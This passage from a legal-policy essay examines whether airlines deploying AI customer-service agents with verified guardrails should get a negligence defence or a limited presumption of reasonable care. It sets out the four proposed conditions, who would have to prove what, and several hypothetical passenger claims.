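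A full defence would defeat all four passengers' claims, even though the proof rebuts none of their complaints. In the worked example, it would also leave 1,000 customers a year with a total of $150,000 in losses from false advice. Supporters might reply that negligence law already leaves some victims unpaid, and that a legislature could require the airline to refund small losses regardless of fault. Refunding these losses in full would cost $1.50 per conversation. That would solve much of the problem for small claims, but a passenger who fell seriously ill after bad advice about medical oxygen would still need to sue, and the defence would defeat that claim.

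### A presumption limited to the proved rules

A legislature could instead write a presumption that applies only when the guardrail checked the agent's tool call that caused the harm and a listed rule addresses that kind of harm. The court would presume that the company took reasonable care in writing and enforcing that rule. The presumption would not cover the company's records, its other channels or what its agent told customers.

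To benefit, the company would have to prove four things:

- **Published scope.** Before the harm, it had published a statement of the rules enforced, the parts of the policy left out, and the tools and messages that the guardrail doesn't check.
- **Independent review.** Someone outside the company and its guardrail supplier had compared the specification with the written policy and reported any differences.
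- **Intact logs.** The company can produce the disputed call, the facts the guardrail used, its decision and the outcome.
- **Prompt updating.** On the day of the harm, the specification matched the current policy, and the published list of tools was complete.

Publishing every detail could help people who want to cheat. If the airline announced that refunds above $500 need an employee's approval, fraudsters would ask for $499. The California law offers a model, since it lets designated auditors redact some information from their reports, for example to protect cybersecurity, if they describe the redaction and keep the full version for five years. An airline could similarly publish the subject of each rule but disclose the exact limit only to the reviewer and the court.

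The reviewer's independence matters because certifiers may compete for clients by lowering their standards, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned. The final California law lets an auditor accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor will still want to be hired again, so the reviewer should also have to sign a clause-by-clause report that a claimant can read.

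The logs must cover the whole interaction, not only the guardrail's decisions. *Acting with AI* treats the full log as the main evidence because it lets a court find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. Colorado's new law requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years after an important decision. That would be a reasonable minimum for these logs too, though companies should keep them longer if the victim has more time to sue.

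Existing models allow too much time for the updating condition. Ohio gives businesses a year to conform to a revised framework, and RISE would reportedly give developers 30 days to update their documentation after releasing a new version or finding a significant failure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that called for a review of audit standards at least once a year. Those periods give companies time to react to changes, some of which they don't control. But an airline decides when a new refund policy or email tool starts, so it can update the specification and the tool list on the same day.

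### Who would have to prove what?

The company should have to prove the four conditions, since it holds the documents. The claimant must prove carelessness even without the presumption. With it, the court could not infer carelessness merely because the agent caused harm or the specification turned out to be wrong, so the claimant would need to identify a particular fault.

A presumption may have little effect. Under the 2025 California amendment, a claimant could have overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found to be contrary. Anyone with a serious negligence claim already needs such evidence, so the amendment would have mainly affected claimants who had no evidence beyond the accident itself.

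| Question | Who proves it? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company meet the four conditions? | Company | Published scope, reviewer's report, logs, history of changes |
| Did the guardrail check this call against a rule addressing this harm? | Company | The log entry and the text of the rule |
| Was the company careless in writing or enforcing the rule? | Claimant, who must identify a particular fault | The written policy, the reviewer's notes, earlier complaints |
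| Was the company careless in some other way? | Claimant, with no presumption against him | History of the booking record, list of tools, the conversation |
| Would proper care have prevented the harm? | Claimant | A replay of the call with the corrected rule or record |

A claimant who has lost $150 can't pay an expert to examine this material. The court should therefore be able to order the company to explain the log in plain language and replay the call at its own expense. A company that failed to hand over relevant records would lose the presumption.

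Under this rule, the passenger with the free bag would still win easily by comparing the baggage table with the specification. The man with the misfiled booking would face a presumption about the ownership rule but not about the record, so he could focus on the employee's mistake. The passengers harmed by the email and the false advice would face no presumption.

The presumption would matter more when the mistake is subtle. Suppose the airline's specification contains the cabin-change mistake from the *NOMOS* tests. A passenger asks for a change that the written policy allows, the guardrail refuses, and she pays for a new ticket. A court might ordinarily infer carelessness from the difference between the policy and the software, but under the presumption she would have to show that a careful reviewer should have noticed the mistake. The airline would answer that the independent reviewer had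 missed it too. She would have a good reply if other passengers had already complained about the same refusal. Even if she lost in negligence, she might still have a claim for breach of contract.

An experienced judge would arguably reach the same results by treating the proof and the review as evidence. The presumption would add some predictability, but the parties might spend more money arguing about its four conditions than the ticket was worth. Its larger benefit may come before any lawsuit, because companies that wanted the presumption would have to publish what their guardrails don't cover and pay someone else to look for mistakes.

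Limiting the presumption to harms that the specification covers would give companies a reason to write more rules. An airline whose specification never mentions medical requests would get no presumption if its agent deleted a passenger's request for oxygen. To get one, the airline would have to add a rule against such deletions, and the guardrail could then block them.
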